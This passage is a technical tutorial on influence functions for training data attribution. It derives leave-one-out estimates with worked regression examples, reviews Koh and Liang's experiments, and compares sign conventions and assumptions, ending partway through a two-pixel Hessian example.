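# Estimating the effect of removing a training point without retraining the model

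## Why explain a prediction by its training data, and why retraining is too costly

Training data attribution connects a model's outputs to individual examples in its training data. Training starts with more or less arbitrary parameters and adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the examples, so the examples account for much of what the model gets right and wrong. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) gives the definition now in use: data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if someone removed a training example or changed its weight.

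Engineers can use data attribution to look for the bad label behind a wrong prediction, and companies that buy data can use it to assess what a vendor's records contributed. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the field should judge attribution by how well it guides decisions about what to train on, but it still names explanation as the method's distinctive contribution.

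The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to delete it, retrain the model, and compare the two models. This is practical for one example and a small model, but it takes too long for every example in a large dataset, or for even a few examples if the model took weeks to train. The influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, uses the trained model and its data to estimate the result of the deletion without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to modern models in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, date the revival of interest within deep learning to that paper.

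### Loss, empirical risk and the leave-one-out effect

A training point $z = (x, y)$ has an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image, and a label or target $y$. The model has $p$ adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, where $p$ ranges from a few dozen in a regression to billions in a language model. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ is a number that measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on $z$.

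Logistic regression is a good example because several of the experiments below use it. The model chooses between two labels, $+1$ and $-1$. It forms a weighted sum of the input's features, $\theta^\top x$, and its loss is $\log(1 + \exp(-y\,\theta^\top x))$, where $y$ is the true label. This loss is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong. If the sum is 3, for example, the loss is about 0.05 when the true label is $+1$ and about 3.05 when it is $-1$.

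Training tries to minimise the average loss over all $n$ training points, which is the empirical risk:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta), \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta R(\theta).$$

The search for the minimum uses gradients. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$ is a list of $p$ slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss on $z$ rises as that parameter increases. At the minimum $\hat\theta$, the gradients of the $n$ points add up to zero, although each point still has a direction in which its own loss would fall. If one point is removed, the remaining gradients no longer add up to zero at $\hat\theta$, so the minimum moves. Data attribution tries to measure how far it moves and how that changes a prediction.

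Write $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters that minimise the summed loss over every point except $z$. (Whether one divides that sum by $n$ or by $n-1$ makes no difference to where the minimum lies.) The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on the parameters is $\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta$. Its effect on the loss at some test point $z_{\text{test}}$ is

$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta).$$

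A positive value means the model does worse on the test point without $z$, so $z$ was helpful, while a negative value means $z$ was harmful. The same subtraction works for any other output, such as the probability the model gives to a particular class.

These definitions assume that the empirical risk has one minimum and that training reaches it. This is true for logistic regression with a little regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), but not for neural networks, where two runs on the same data can end at different parameters just because they started from different random values.

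### Attribution to features and attribution to data

Most explanation methods treat the trained model as fixed and identify which parts of the input its output depends on. This approach, called feature attribution, does not consider the training data.

Saliency maps are the classic case. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes them from the score $S_c(I)$ that an image classifier gives to class $c$ for an image $I$. The score is a complicated function of the pixels, but near a particular image $I_0$ it is approximately linear, $S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b$, where $w$ is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels at $I_0$. Each pixel's value in the map is the absolute value of its entry in $w$, or the largest of its three absolute values if the image is in colour. The highest values mark the pixels where a small change would move the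 score most. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to get gradients.

Local surrogate models do something similar without derivatives. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which switches parts of one input on and off (words in a text, patches in an image), records how the model's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients explain that one prediction.

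Feature attribution can identify the words behind a prediction without explaining why the model uses them, as an example in *Why Should I Trust You?* shows. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible, was trained to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but on only 57.3% of a fresh set of web pages about the two subjects. LIME exposed a fault that the test score had hidden. The predictions depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" carried weight because it occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts had the label "Atheism". Someone had to count the posts to find this, because LIME only listed the words.

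In that example, getting from the feature to the data was easy because one can search a text for a word. But this approach can fail if the map of important features doesn't reflect what the model learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 cat pictures, 4,800 dog pictures and a translucent watermark. In one version of the training set, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped tell them apart. In a second version, it was on half the pictures of each animal, and a third had no watermarks. The models trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 on similar test images to 0.79 on images where the watermark carried no information.

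A good explanation ought to assign much more importance to the watermark for those models than for the others. None of the five methods tested did. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. Even models trained without watermarks produced maps that highlighted the watermark, and the maps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a model. All five methods pass signals backwards through a network, and LIME was not tested, so the result doesn't discredit feature attribution as a whole. It does still count against using heat maps to identify training faults. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a checklist for people who publish such maps, includes a test of whether the attribution depends on the learned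 parameters and the training labels.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes a more general criticism of attribution maps for vision models. The maps show which region of the image the model's decision came from, but not what about that region mattered, so the viewer has to guess.

Data attribution varies the training data instead of the input features. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* and found that they share nearly all their techniques. Leave-one-out retraining switches training points on and off, much as LIME does with words. Saliency maps and influence functions are both derivatives, the first with respect to pixels and the second with respect to the weight of a training point. The approaches differ in the question they address, since feature attribution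 is about a particular input and model, while data attribution is about how the model came to be the way it is.

Explaining a prediction by its training data also has limits. A score for a training point doesn't identify which property of the point mattered. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, describe this problem for explanations that show a user similar examples. If the examples are all red and round, the user may credit the colour when the model relied on the shape. A user could misread a list of influential points in the same way. Leave-one-out effects also measure each point separately and, as Zhang and colleagues note, miss the interactions between points. If fifty documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, so all fifty could score close to zero even though the model learned the fact from them. The analyst also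 needs the training data, which the developers of most commercial models do not publish, whereas a saliency map needs only the model.

### Four children in a hospital dataset

Koh and Liang built an example of a fault in the training data that was hard to spot in the model. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a diabetic patient would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The training set held about 20,000 patients from more than a hundred US hospitals, with 127 features for each, including age, sex, length of stay and test results. It contained 24 children under the age of ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, which raised the readmission rate among young children from 3 in 24 (12.5%) to 3 in 4 (75%). A model trained on the altered data misclassified many of the children in the test set.

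Suppose an analyst sees these errors but doesn't know about the missing 20. A common approach is to inspect the coefficients, since each feature in a logistic regression has one weight. When Koh and Liang tried this, the indicator for being a child did not stand out, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients.

They then randomly picked one test child whom the model had got wrong, and used the influence function to estimate how much each training point had contributed to the loss on that child. The four children in the training data were the most influential, each 30 to 40 times as much as the next patient. The one who had not returned to hospital was strongly helpful, and the other three were strongly harmful. A variant of the calculation, which measures sensitivity to the individual features of a training point, showed that the child indicator was a large part of the reason.

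This is a striking result for four records in 20,000, but raw coefficients are a weak baseline. In a logistic regression, a feature contributes its coefficient times its value. For any particular patient, many of the 127 values may well be zero, so a feature attribution for that one child might have ranked the child indicator a good deal higher than fifteenth. That would have shown that being a child raised the predicted risk, but not that this effect came from four patients, which a person needs to know to fix it. An analyst who already suspected age could have found the fault quickly by tabulating readmissions by age group. Influence scores are useful when nobody suspects age, or when there is no convenient column to tabulate. Koh and Liang also planted the fault themselves, and it suits the method because it involves a tiny group with a feature that almost nobody else in the data shares.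 A fault spread over thousands of ordinary records would not produce such a gap between the fourth and fifth records on the list.

### One correct answer, two sets of training images

Data attribution can also reveal differences between models that make the same correct prediction. Koh and Liang took 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and trained two classifiers on them. One was Inception v3, a deep network from Google, with every layer frozen except the last. The frozen layers had already learned general visual features from other images, so only the last layer, a simple classifier, learned from the dogs and fish. The other was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which treats two images as similar when their raw pixel values are close.

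They chose a test image of a fish that both models classified correctly and computed the influence of every training image on each model's loss. For the support vector machine, influence fell to almost nothing as pixel distance from the test image grew. Nearby fish images helped the prediction, while nearby dog images harmed it. The support vector machine behaved like a soft nearest-neighbour search, which gives a new image the label of the training images most similar to it.

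For the Inception network, a training image's influence was much less related to its pixel distance from the test image. Both fish and dogs could help or harm the prediction, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs that looked nothing like the test fish. Koh and Liang concluded from the two most helpful images overall that the network had picked up the distinctive look of a clownfish, whereas the support vector machine had matched images superficially.

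Both models classified this image correctly, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them here. The influence scores give a reason to expect the models to fail on different images. For example, the pixel-matching model should be more likely to misclassify a fish against an unusual background. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one test image and the remark about clownfish is based on looking at two pictures. The plot of influence against pixel distance is the stronger part of the evidence, since it covers all 1,800 training images.

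The dogs that helped to classify a fish also show why similarity is a poor substitute for influence. Retrieving the training images nearest to the test image takes little compute, and people find the results easy to accept. But an image can resemble the test image and have no effect on the prediction, because the model would have classified it correctly anyway, and an image that looks quite different can matter a great deal. In another experiment, with handwritten 1s and 7s, Koh and Liang found training images of a 7 that reduced the model's confidence on a test image that was also a 7. The survey by Poché and colleagues likewise distinguishes similar examples, which are closest to the query, from influential examples, which change the model's decision boundary.

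### The price of retraining once per point

All of these influence scores are estimates. Computing the exact leave-one-out effects would require training $n$ more models, each on $n - 1$ points. This training would take a lot of compute, but it would only have to be done once. Finding the effect of each training point on a new prediction would then only require running all $n$ models on the new test input.

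For one of their tests, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with $n = 55{,}000$ training images and $p = 7{,}840$ parameters (784 pixels for each of ten digits). They give no training time, but if each run took one minute, retraining once without each image would take 55,000 minutes, or about 38 days on one machine. At ten seconds per run, it would take a little over six days, or an hour and a half on a hundred machines. This is wasteful but feasible. With a network that needs an hour to train, the total would be 55,000 hours, more than six years, for a dataset that is tiny by present standards. When Koh and Liang wanted to check their estimates on a convolutional network, they cut the training set to 10% of MNIST and the network to 2,616 parameters because repeated retraining took so much computation.

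Randomness in training increases the number of runs needed. If two runs on the same data give different models, comparing one model trained with a point and one trained without it cannot separate the point's effect from chance, so one has to average over many such pairs. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for GPT-2 small, a language model that was then seven years old. To measure the effect of 50 removals, it used 50 random seeds and trained 51 models per seed, one on all the data and 50 with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

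Estimating the cost of retraining a current language model once for each training document requires the computing time and the number of documents, and few developers publish both. The Allen Institute for AI published them for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter Think model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. That is roughly 1.38 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

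Only part of that time went on the main body of text. The initial pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, so:

- 9.5 × 24 × 512 = 116,736 GPU-hours
- 35 × 24 × 1,024 = 860,160 GPU-hours
- together 976,896 GPU-hours, or about 1.95 million dollars at the same price

The text for this stage consisted of 3.87 billion documents. Retraining once for each document would take about $3.8 \times 10^{15}$ GPU-hours. At 44.5 days per run, the same cluster would need about 470 million years. These estimates are about seven percent too high, because training of the 32-billion-parameter model stopped after 5.5 trillion of the full mix's 5.93 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so it never reached some of the documents.

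Even for a sample of only 1,000 documents, retraining without each one in turn would cost about 1.95 billion dollars. A cheaper model would still be too expensive to retrain this many times. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts its full training pipeline at about 250,000 GPU-hours and 500,000 euros, so a thousand repetitions would cost about 500 million euros.

Even if we paid to retrain the model without one document, we might not be able to measure the effect. An average Olmo 3 document holds about 1,500 of the nearly six trillion training tokens. Removing it would shift the empirical risk by less than one part in a billion, and the effect on most outputs would very likely be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between two training runs. To detect it, we would have to repeat each removal with many seeds, as *LoRIF* did at a scale where that was practical.

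Exact retraining is therefore used mainly to check estimates on small models. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) explains that rigorous verification for language models requires leave-one-out retraining, but because this takes so much computation, researchers also judge attribution scores by their usefulness in other tasks, such as tracing a fact to its source or choosing good training data. A method can do well at those tasks without estimating the leave-one-out effect accurately.

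### Where the alternative came from

Statisticians studied this problem when datasets were small enough to print on a page. The jackknife judges how reliable an estimate is by recomputing it with each observation left out in turn. In 1972 Louis Jaeckel described a version that lowers an observation's weight by an infinitesimal amount instead of deleting it. Frank Hampel's 1974 influence curve, from robust statistics (the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin), describes how an estimate responds to a trace of contamination at any given value. From 1977 R. Dennis Cook applied deletion to linear regression, measuring how far the fitted coefficients move when one observation is removed. His later work with Sanford Weisberg set out the theory that machine learning researchers now cite. An example in their 1980 paper had only 24 observations and 10 parameters, so exact answers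 took little computation, and the purpose of the mathematics was to understand a regression rather than to save computing time. Other statisticians extended the work to more general models in the 1980s and 1990s, and a few machine learning papers after 2004 used influence functions to study kernel methods. Koh and Liang's contribution in 2017 was largely computational. They showed how to compute the estimate for a model with many parameters using operations that ordinary deep learning software already supplied, and they tested it on a neural network that breaks the theory's assumptions. Their method, like Jaeckel's, considers a tiny change in one point's weight instead of deleting the point. It computes how the trained parameters respond to that change and extrapolates linearly to the weight at which the point is gone.

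## From a small change of weight to an estimate of removal

Each training point's loss enters the empirical risk with the same weight, $1/n$. To study one point $z$, we can add an extra weight $\epsilon$ to its loss and minimise again:

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z} = \arg\min_\theta \big\{ R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \big\}.$$

The usual name for this is up-weighting, although $\epsilon$ can also be negative. At $\epsilon = 0$ the result is the trained model $\hat\theta$. At $\epsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the point's own share of the empirical risk:

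$$R(\theta) - \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z_i \neq z} L(z_i,\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes the loss on $z$ and leaves the summed loss over the other points, divided by $n$, which $\hat\theta_{-z}$ minimizes. As $\epsilon$ goes from $0$ to $-1/n$, the minimizer therefore follows a continuous path from the trained model to the model without $z$. The influence function gives the direction and speed of this path at $\epsilon = 0$. The removal estimate follows the tangent line from there to $\epsilon = -1/n$.

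A regression with one parameter is simple enough to show every step. Take four training points $(x, y)$: (1,1), (1,2), (2,2) and (2,6). The model predicts $\theta x$, a straight line through the origin, and the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$. The slope of the empirical risk is $2.5\,\theta - 4.75$, which is zero at $\hat\theta = 1.9$. There, the gradients of the four points, in order, are 0.9, −0.1, 3.6 and −4.4, and they sum to zero.

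Now add weight $\epsilon$ to the point (1,2). The slope of the new objective is zero when

$$2.5\,\theta - 4.75 + \epsilon(\theta - 2) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\theta_{\epsilon,z} = \frac{4.75 + 2\epsilon}{2.5 + \epsilon}.$$

At $\epsilon = -1/4$ this gives $4.25/2.25 = 1.8889$, the same slope as a fit to the other three points, so the exact leave-one-out effect of (1,2) is −0.0111. Most models have no such formula for the path, but one can still find the path's derivative at $\epsilon = 0$.

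### Differentiating the condition for a minimum

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}) = 0.$$

The left side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ changes, which means that its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. The weight $\epsilon$ appears in front of the second gradient, and it also affects both gradients through the parameters. The product rule and the chain rule together give

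$$\Big[\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}) + \epsilon\, \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z})\Big]\frac{d\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}) = 0.$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ removes the second term in the brackets and turns $\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}$ back into $\hat\theta$. The term that is left, $\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$, is the Hessian $H$. It has $p$ rows and $p$ columns, and each entry is the rate at which the slope in one parameter changes as another parameter increases. The equation is now

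$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

a system of $p$ linear equations in $p$ unknowns. Its solution is the influence of $z$ on the parameters:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the removal estimate:

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{I}(z) = \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

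In the four-point regression, the Hessian is 2.5 and the loss gradient for the point (1,2) is −0.1. The influence is $-(-0.1)/2.5 = 0.04$, so giving this point more weight would raise the slope of the line. The estimated change in slope from removing the point is $-0.04/4 = -0.01$, and the exact change is −0.0111.

Koh and Liang describe the calculation as a single Newton step, a standard optimisation method that replaces a function with a quadratic approximation and moves to the minimum of that approximation. Near $\hat\theta$, the empirical risk is approximately $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta$ plus a constant, where $\Delta$ is the displacement from $\hat\theta$. Extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$ adds the linear term $\epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top \Delta$, which moves the minimum to $\Delta = -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.

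This picture also explains the missing 0.0011. The bowl is exact for the regression because its empirical risk is quadratic. But deleting (1,2) also removes the curvature it contributed, which lowers the total from 2.5 to 2.25. The estimate divides 0.025 by 2.5, while the exact answer divides it by 2.25. The difference hardly matters for this point, but it can be serious for points that have a large effect on the fit.

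### From the parameters to a prediction

A shift in the parameters is rarely what an analyst wants to know about, particularly when there are millions of them. The chain rule converts it into a change in the loss at a test point:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top \mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

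As before, multiplying by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of removal:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Suppose the test point in the regression is (1,3). The line passes below it, at 1.9, and the gradient of its loss is −1.1. The influence of (1,2) on this loss is $-1.1 \times 0.04 = -0.044$, so the removal estimate is +0.011. The exact change is 0.0123. Without (1,2), the line would be lower and miss the test point by more, so (1,2) is helpful here. For the test point (3,5), (1,2) is harmful. The line predicts 5.7 there, which is too high, and the gradient is 2.1. The removal estimate is −0.021, and the exact change is −0.0228. Whether a training point helps or harms therefore depends on the test point as well as the training point.

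Estimating the change in test loss from the change in parameters adds another straight-line approximation, which is inexact because the test loss curves as the parameters move. For (1,3), this approximation causes less than a tenth of the error, and the rest comes from the estimate of the parameter change.

The tutorial *Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation* works out two further cases. The first replaces the test loss with the model's output, such as a predicted value or a class score, so the gradient of that output replaces $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$. At $x = 3$, the estimated change in the regression's prediction is $3 \times (-0.01) = -0.03$. The second case uses the training point itself as the test point. The removal estimate is then $\tfrac1n \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, which cannot be negative if $H$ is positive definite (a condition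 explained below). This is reasonable, because removing a point from the training data should not improve the model's performance on that point. For (1,2), the estimated rise in loss is 0.001 and the exact rise is about 0.0012.

### Where the assumptions enter

The derivation assumes that the gradient of the empirical risk is zero at $\hat\theta$. If training stopped early, this is false, and minimising again would move the parameters even if no point's weight had changed. The loss doesn't have to be the lowest possible, however. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, derive the same expression at any stationary point (a point with zero gradient) where the Hessian is invertible. The formula then describes how that solution shifts. Reading the result as a leave-one-out effect also requires assuming that retraining would reach the shifted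 solution rather than another, which is guaranteed if the minimum is unique.

The next step differentiates a gradient, so the loss must have a second derivative. The loss of a support vector machine has a corner, where it has no second derivative. Absolute error, $|\theta x - y|$, consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. A Hessian built from such losses is zero and has no inverse.

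Solving for the derivative also assumes that it exists, meaning that the minimum moves smoothly as the weight changes. Koh and Liang use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value plus its slope times the distance, and they describe their argument as not fully rigorous. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) fills this gap with the implicit function theorem. It shows that a unique, differentiable path of solutions passes through $\hat\theta$ when the weighted objective is twice continuously differentiable and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive number in every direction.

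Finally, the solution contains $H^{-1}$, so $H$ must have an inverse. The standard assumption is that $H$ is positive definite, meaning that $v^\top H v > 0$ for every nonzero direction $v$. The empirical risk then curves upwards in every direction. This assumption can fail in ordinary datasets. If a table lists each person's height in both centimetres and inches, a linear regression can shift weight from one column to the other without changing any prediction. The empirical risk is flat in that direction, and $H$ has no inverse. A penalty on large parameters fixes this by adding curvature in every direction. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) notes that a convex loss plus such a penalty is strongly convex and has exactly one minimum for any dataset.

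Koh and Liang state the assumption as strict convexity, which means that between any two points on the surface, the surface lies strictly below the straight line joining them. This is not quite enough, because a strictly convex function such as $\theta^4$ can have a second derivative of zero at its minimum. Adding a small tilt $\epsilon\theta$ to $\theta^4$ moves the minimum at a rate that is infinite at $\epsilon = 0$. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) requires an invertible Hessian as a separate condition, which rules this case out.

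Everything so far concerns the derivative at $\epsilon = 0$. Extrapolating to $\epsilon = -1/n$ makes sense only if the objective still has a minimum there. Bae and colleagues observe that even if every point's loss is strongly convex, the weighted objective is guaranteed to be strongly convex only up to full removal. Beyond that, $z$ has a negative weight, so a larger loss on $z$ lowers the objective. Logistic regression with a penalty meets all the conditions, while neural networks usually violate several of them.

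### Signs and scales

Published influence scores differ in sign and scale, and a reader who assumes the wrong sign will mistake helpful points for harmful ones. Koh and Liang report the derivative with respect to added weight, so a positive $\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}})$ means that more weight on $z$ raises the test loss and $z$ is harmful. Bae and colleagues subtract $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ from the objective instead of adding it, so removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = +1/n$ and the derivative loses its minus sign.

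*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, without the minus sign or the factor $1/n$. A positive score means the point is helpful. For the training point (1,2) and the test point (1,3), this score is 0.044, Koh and Liang's influence is −0.044, and the removal estimate is 0.011. Dropping $1/n$ doesn't affect a ranking, but the score is no longer a predicted change in loss.

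Geertsema and Geertsema keep the new weight inside the average, so their derivative already contains the factor $1/n$. Every point has a weight of 1, and removal lowers it to 0. An older convention from robust statistics mixes the data and the point $z$ in proportions $1-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The other points gain weight as $z$ loses it, and $z$ is removed when $\epsilon = -1/(n-1)$, as in the leave-one-out derivation in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022).

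The table applies each convention to the point (1,2), whose removal changes the slope by exactly −0.0111.

| Convention | Change that removes the point | Derivative of the slope | Removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang: add $\epsilon$ | −1/4 | 0.04 | −0.0100 |
| Bae and colleagues: subtract $\epsilon$ | +1/4 | −0.04 | −0.0100 |
| Geertsema and Geertsema: weight inside the average | −1 | 0.01 | −0.0100 |
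| *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*: mixture | −1/3 | 0.04 | −0.0133 |

The last row, the mixture, differs from the others in more than notation. All four paths end at the same model, but the mixture takes a different route, and a straight-line estimate along that route overshoots. The two estimates differ by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, a difference of a third in this example and a negligible one with 50,000 points.

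Shifting weight can also estimate the effect of changing a point instead of deleting it. We add weight $\epsilon$ to the new version and subtract it from the old one, and the swap is complete at $\epsilon = +1/n$. The change to the point can be large, such as a replaced word or a flipped label, because the weights still move gradually. If we replace (1,2) with (1,1.9), the new point lies on the line and has no influence. The estimated change is $\tfrac14(0 - 0.04) = -0.01$, and refitting gives exactly the same value. Koh and Liang print this formula with $-1/n$ in front, which would give +0.01. Their next formula, for small changes to the input, has the correct sign.

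### What happens to the regulariser

Most practical models have a regularisation penalty, such as $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. Koh and Liang and Bae and colleagues include it in each point's loss, so deleting a point also deletes one copy of the penalty. Geertsema and Geertsema keep the penalty outside the sum over points, so removals do not affect it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) also keeps it separate when it up-weights a whole domain, a group of training data from one source.

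The Hessian is the same whether or not each point's loss includes the penalty, because it describes the full objective. Including the penalty adds $\lambda\hat\theta$ to the point's gradient, which changes the removal estimate for the parameters by $\tfrac{1}{n}H^{-1}\lambda\hat\theta$.

The sign of the estimate can depend on whether part of the penalty is removed with the point. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac14\theta^2$ to the four-point regression, so that $\lambda = 0.5$, lowers the fitted slope to 1.583 and raises the Hessian to 3. If the full penalty stays, the gradient of (1,2) is −0.417 and the removal estimate is −0.035. If a quarter of the penalty is removed with the point, the gradient becomes 0.375 and the estimate is +0.031. Both estimates are about right, since retraining changes the slope by −0.038 in the first case and +0.036 in the second. Removing the point flattens the line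 because the point lay above it, but the penalty also reduces the slope, and removing a quarter of it steepens the line by more than the loss of the point flattens it.

The discrepancy and the effects of single points both shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so the discrepancy still matters in large datasets. It is small only when $\lambda$ is small. It is also the same for every training point, so it doesn't change the ranking of points for a given test loss, provided that loss leaves out the penalty. It can still move the cutoff between helpful and harmful points. Folding is right if retraining would add a fixed penalty to the average loss, and a separate penalty is right if retraining would add a fixed penalty to the summed loss.

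### Why badly fitted points count more

Logistic regression makes the general formula easier to interpret. Write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the function that turns the weighted sum $\theta^\top x$ into a probability. The gradient of a point's loss is $-\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\,y\,x$. The factor $\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Substituting this gradient for both the training point and the test point gives Koh and Liang's expression:

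$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = -\,y_{\text{test}}\,y \;\cdot\; \sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\hat\theta^\top x_{\text{test}}) \;\cdot\; \sigma(-y\,\hat\theta^\top x) \;\cdot\; x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x.$$

The product of the labels is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. The next two factors measure how wrong the model is about the test point and about the training point. When the weighted sum is 3, a training point with the label $+1$ has a factor of 0.047, and one with the label $-1$ has a factor of 0.953. With the same features, the misclassified point therefore counts twenty times as much as the correctly classified one. This factor never exceeds 1 in logistic regression, but with squared error it is the residual, the difference between the label and the prediction, which has no upper limit. A single extreme label can then have a very large influence.

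Geertsema and Geertsema prove a general version of this. For squared error, logistic loss and the loss used for modelling counts, a point's influence on a prediction equals its residual multiplied by the prediction's sensitivity to that point's label. In the four-point regression, raising the label of (1,2) by one unit would raise the slope by 0.1. The point's residual is also 0.1, because its label is 2 and the line passes through 1.9. The product, 0.01, is the size of the removal estimate. To first order, deleting a point has the same effect as moving its label onto the fitted line. The true effect of deletion is slightly larger in this example because a point moved onto the line still constrains the fit.

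A point the model fits perfectly therefore has no influence, even if changing its label would change the model a great deal. Geertsema and Geertsema demonstrated this difference between influence and label sensitivity on California census data, in which house values above $500,000 all appear as $500,001. They trained a small neural network, raised the capped values by 20%, retrained from the existing parameters and compared the shifts in the predictions with both estimates. Label sensitivity had an $R^2$ of 0.994 and influence had 0.237, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average shift. The influence function did poorly because it estimates the effect of changing weights, and the swap described above already handles changed labels. But a list of the most influential points can be a poor guide to which labels to change.

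### What the inverse Hessian adds

The last factor in the logistic formula, $x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x$, compares the features of the two points. Without $H^{-1}$ it would be a plain inner product, which is large when the same features are active in both. The Hessian adjusts this comparison for the rest of the training data:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(\hat\theta^\top x_i)\,\sigma(-\hat\theta^\top x_i)\,x_i x_i^\top.$$

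Koh and Liang interpret $H^{-1}$ as a measure of the other training points' resistance to a change. If many points vary along some direction in feature space, moving the parameters that way raises the loss on many of them, so the curvature is high and $H^{-1}$ shrinks the influence. If few points vary along it, the parameters can move with little increase in loss, and $H^{-1}$ magnifies the influence. Points near the decision boundary contribute most to the resistance because each point's contribution is weighted by the product of the two class probabilities. This product is 0.25 when the classes are equally likely, but only 0.045 when the weighted sum is 3.

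The hospital dataset is an extreme case. Only four of about 20,000 patients were children, so the curvature along the child indicator was at most $4 \times 0.25 / 20{,}000 = 0.00005$, apart from any penalty. For a feature that half the patients share, it could be as high as 0.125, or 2,500 times as much. This comparison ignores the connections between features, but it probably explains much of the gap between the four children and everyone else.

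The Hessian can also change the sign of an influence, which is harder to see. Take images with just two pixels that usually light up together, so that

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

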